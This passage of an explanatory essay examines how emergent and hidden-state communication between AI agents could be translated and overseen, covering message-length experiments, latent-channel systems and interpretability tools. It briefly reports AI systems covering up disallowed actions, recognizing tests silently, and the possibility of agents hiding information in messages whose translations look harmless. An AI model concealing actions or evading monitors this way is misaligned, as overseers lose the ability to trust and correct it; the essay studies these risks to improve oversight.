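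A translator can match words to the right categories and still miss the message, for example when a speaker has two words for red that the listener treats differently. Messages can also do more than name things. In a referential game, every word effectively means "the target is this one", but agents that work together might also ask questions, give orders or issue warnings. The word for red could then mean "cut the red wire" or "leave the red wire alone", and even a perfect dictionary of color terms would not show which.

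### Messages longer than one word

In the color experiments, the speaker usually sent a single word. More advanced agents will probably send sequences, and networks don't automatically keep them short. In human languages, common words tend to be shorter than rare ones, as the linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether networks would develop the same pattern.

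The speaker network described one of 1,000 items with a string of symbols, and the listener network had to identify the item. The most common item came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. The pairs that learned the game gave the most common items the longest messages, which is the opposite of what people do. The table shows average length, weighted by how often each item or word occurs. For these results, the speaker had 40 symbols and could send up to 30 per message, including one that marked the end.

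| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic words | 3.14 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

The preference for long messages seems to come from the listener. Untrained speakers had no such preference, but untrained listeners responded more distinctly to the networks' long messages than to shorter codes or human words. The networks also faced no penalty for speaking, whereas people have a reason to save effort.

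Chaabouni and colleagues found that a penalty for each symbol gave common items shorter messages, as in human languages. But fewer pairs of agents learned the game, and none did when the penalty was too large. Kobrock and colleagues also penalized long messages, and their agents used more ambiguous words when they shared a context. A translator who doesn't know the context would have trouble with such a language.

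Long messages can be easy to translate, but they leave room for other information, which is the greater problem. A dictionary with 1,000 entries would cover everything in the 2019 game. Picking out one of 1,000 items takes at most 10 bits, while a string of 29 symbols, each with 39 possible values, can carry about 153. These speakers had nothing else to send, but an agent with more information could put it in the remaining space, and a translator who had correctly matched every message to its item might never notice.

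### Hidden states instead of words

Language models can also communicate without words. As a model processes text, it represents each token at every layer of the network as a list of numbers called a hidden state. It caches other numbers computed from the hidden states and uses them to produce later tokens. To write, the model converts its final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and discards the rest of the information.

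*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods that pass hidden states, caches or similar data directly from one model to another. Liu calculates that a single token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. But the raw figure counts every digit of every number, and a receiver may be able to use very little of that capacity.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called LatentMAS. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each of the first three runs for a set number of steps, feeding its final hidden state back in as input instead of choosing a word, and then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. On average, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents communicating in text, and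 about four times as fast. With a different arrangement of agents, the gain in accuracy was 4.6%. These gains are modest compared with the researchers' theoretical estimate that reasoning in hidden states could be hundreds of times as efficient as reasoning in text.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, reran LatentMAS on seven benchmarks and got a much worse result. They used default settings, whereas Zou and colleagues had tuned theirs. They also tested a version in which the final agent saw the other agents' instructions but received no messages from them. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen3.

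| What the final agent received | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 77.06 | 79.14 |
| The other agents' instructions, without messages | 79.16 | 81.64 |
| Instructions and text messages | 80.56 | 82.99 |
| Instructions and hidden-state messages | 72.92 | 64.20 |

In these runs, the agents performed worse with hidden-state messages than with no messages. The larger model's performance fell the most on programming tasks. Much of its loss came from the step that converts a hidden state into a suitable input, and removing that step largely restored its performance. The smaller model converted hidden states almost exactly, but it still did worse as the agents took more hidden steps.

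It is unclear whether hidden-state messages make agents more accurate, and better engineering could change the answer. The gain in speed is easier to explain. The agents are faster because they don't have to write out long messages and read them again. Developers could adopt such systems for the speed alone.

The agents can also be different models. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a conversion. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a learned converter that gave better results than text across a range of tasks. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built a far smaller converter that was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text in early experiments.

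Hidden states are harder to study than color words because they don't form a fixed list. Two are almost never identical, so researchers can't count how often an agent uses each one. Agents that communicate through hidden states may also lack the pressure toward simple codes that came with a discrete channel.

### What the receiver uses

A translator only has to account for what the receiver uses from a hidden state, though. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measured part of this by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different question in the same test. If the receiver did just as well, the content of the original message couldn't have mattered.

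On the MATH-500 set of math problems, messages raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3 model by 15 percentage points. When these were replaced with messages from other questions, 8.33 points of the gain remained, so only 6.67 points depended on what the sender had worked out about the question. For the larger model, most of the gain remained after the swap. A message can therefore be helpful without conveying an idea for a translator to find.

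A message's content can also matter when the message has little overall effect. On an easier set of math problems, messages lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1 point, but messages from other questions lowered it by 6.17 points, so content from the matching question offset most of the harm. This result comes from only 100 questions, and both effects went in the opposite direction in the larger model.

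Finding information in a message therefore doesn't show what the message communicates. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the subject of a question from the agents' hidden states. They could recover some of it, but less as the agents took more hidden steps, and the finer details faded first. But the receiver may ignore information that a classifier detects. The earlier experiments with discrete symbols raised the same problem, because a speaker's messages carried information about a number that the listener already knew.

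### A larger world

In color games, researchers can also check a proposed translation against all 330 chips, but there is no complete list of the things that agents might discuss while writing software or running a company. If a signal has an unusual meaning in one situation out of 10,000, testing 1,000 randomly chosen situations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

Advanced agents may also need to distinguish things that people don't. Agents that run a data center might have a signal for a particular combination of temperature, workload and electricity price. English has no word for this, but an engineer could describe it because people measure the same quantities. A signal that depends on a pattern across thousands of measurements would be much harder to explain, because a translator could list every measurement without helping anyone understand the pattern.

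The agents in the color games also gained nothing by misleading outsiders. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Agents that did this could send each other messages whose translations seem plausible and harmless. Showing that a method translates cooperative agents well wouldn't show that it works on agents that hide what they are doing.

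### Agents that already use human language

The best reason for hope about translation may be that current agents rarely invent a language from scratch. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems coordinate only through natural language. People can read their messages without first working out what the words refer to.

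These agents could still drift from ordinary usage, as the small networks did after learning English color words. But language models have learned human vocabulary far better than those networks had, and in the drift experiments, learning rare words better reduced the drift. Continued training on human text would probably reduce it too.

Readable messages can also leave out important information. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. An agent with this ability could send another agent a correct instruction in plain English without giving the reason for it. Translating the message would not reveal that reason, because it stayed inside the model.

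### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers are developing tools to read this hidden part. The simplest produce something like a word-for-word translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that converts a model's activity at an intermediate layer into a list of tokens. It was more reliable than earlier versions at revealing the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. But a list of words doesn't show how they are related. For example, "bridge", "weight" and "fail" might mean that the bridge will fail or that someone is worried it might.

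*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's internal activity in text. A second model receives that activity and writes a description of it. A third model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train the second and third models together, rewarding them when the reconstruction closely matches the original.

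This is a reconstruction game like the ones with color chips, except that the target is a model's internal state and the players already know English. That knowledge matters because the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be understandable to people, or even true. The researchers still found that the descriptions became more informative during training. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

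The game has the same weakness as the games in which color words drifted. The two models could give private meanings to details that a human reader would ignore, such as the order of two adjectives. Researchers could detect this by having another model paraphrase the description before the reconstructor reads it. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the pair was probably relying on more than the ordinary meaning of the words.

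A close reconstruction can also miss something small but important. Suppose 99% of the variation in a model's internal activity reflects the topic of a conversation, and 1% reflects whether the model is about to hide an error. A description that covers only the topic could still receive 99% of the possible reward.

Lindsey argues that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect their internal activity directly. It should be possible in principle to apply such tools to messages between agents, since a sender that passes on its cache also computes the hidden states that the cache is computed from. Zou and colleagues already include a debugging mode that converts their agents' hidden steps into text. Such a converter needs access to the sender's internal activity, so outsiders who could only intercept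 messages would find them harder to translate.

### Design choices and their costs

The evidence favors keeping agents on human language where people need to oversee them. This could make them about four times slower, by the estimate of Zou and colleagues. It is unclear whether it would also make them less accurate, since text did better than hidden states in the rerun by Yang and colleagues.

Liu describes a compromise in which agents use text for final answers and justifications, and hidden states for everything in between. People can read the text, but the justifications may not match what the agents told one another. To catch agents planning something harmful, people would most need to read the hidden-state messages.

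The experiments support rewarding accurate descriptions as well as success when agents develop their own vocabulary, but this can lower their success rate. In the photograph experiment, the agents with the most English-like vocabulary succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 95% for those trained only to succeed. Some of the gap may come from restricting agents to single words, so it might be smaller if they could combine words. Giving agents more practice with rare human words seems less harmful to success, because it reduced drift without lowering success in the color experiment with one listener.

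Developers who use hidden states could test their translations by replacing the hidden-state message with its translation in a small share of tasks and checking whether the receiver does as well. As a control, they would also need to try the translation of a message from an unrelated task, because Zhang and Emu found that even irrelevant messages can help. If text makes a task take four times as long, testing 5% of tasks would add about 15% to the total time, and the control would add the same amount again.

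A translation that passes the test could still leave out a rare signal. If agents use a signal in one task out of 1,000, losing it can lower the average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a test of this size would probably miss. Developers could look for such signals by testing unusual situations more often, especially those where a misunderstood message could do serious harm.
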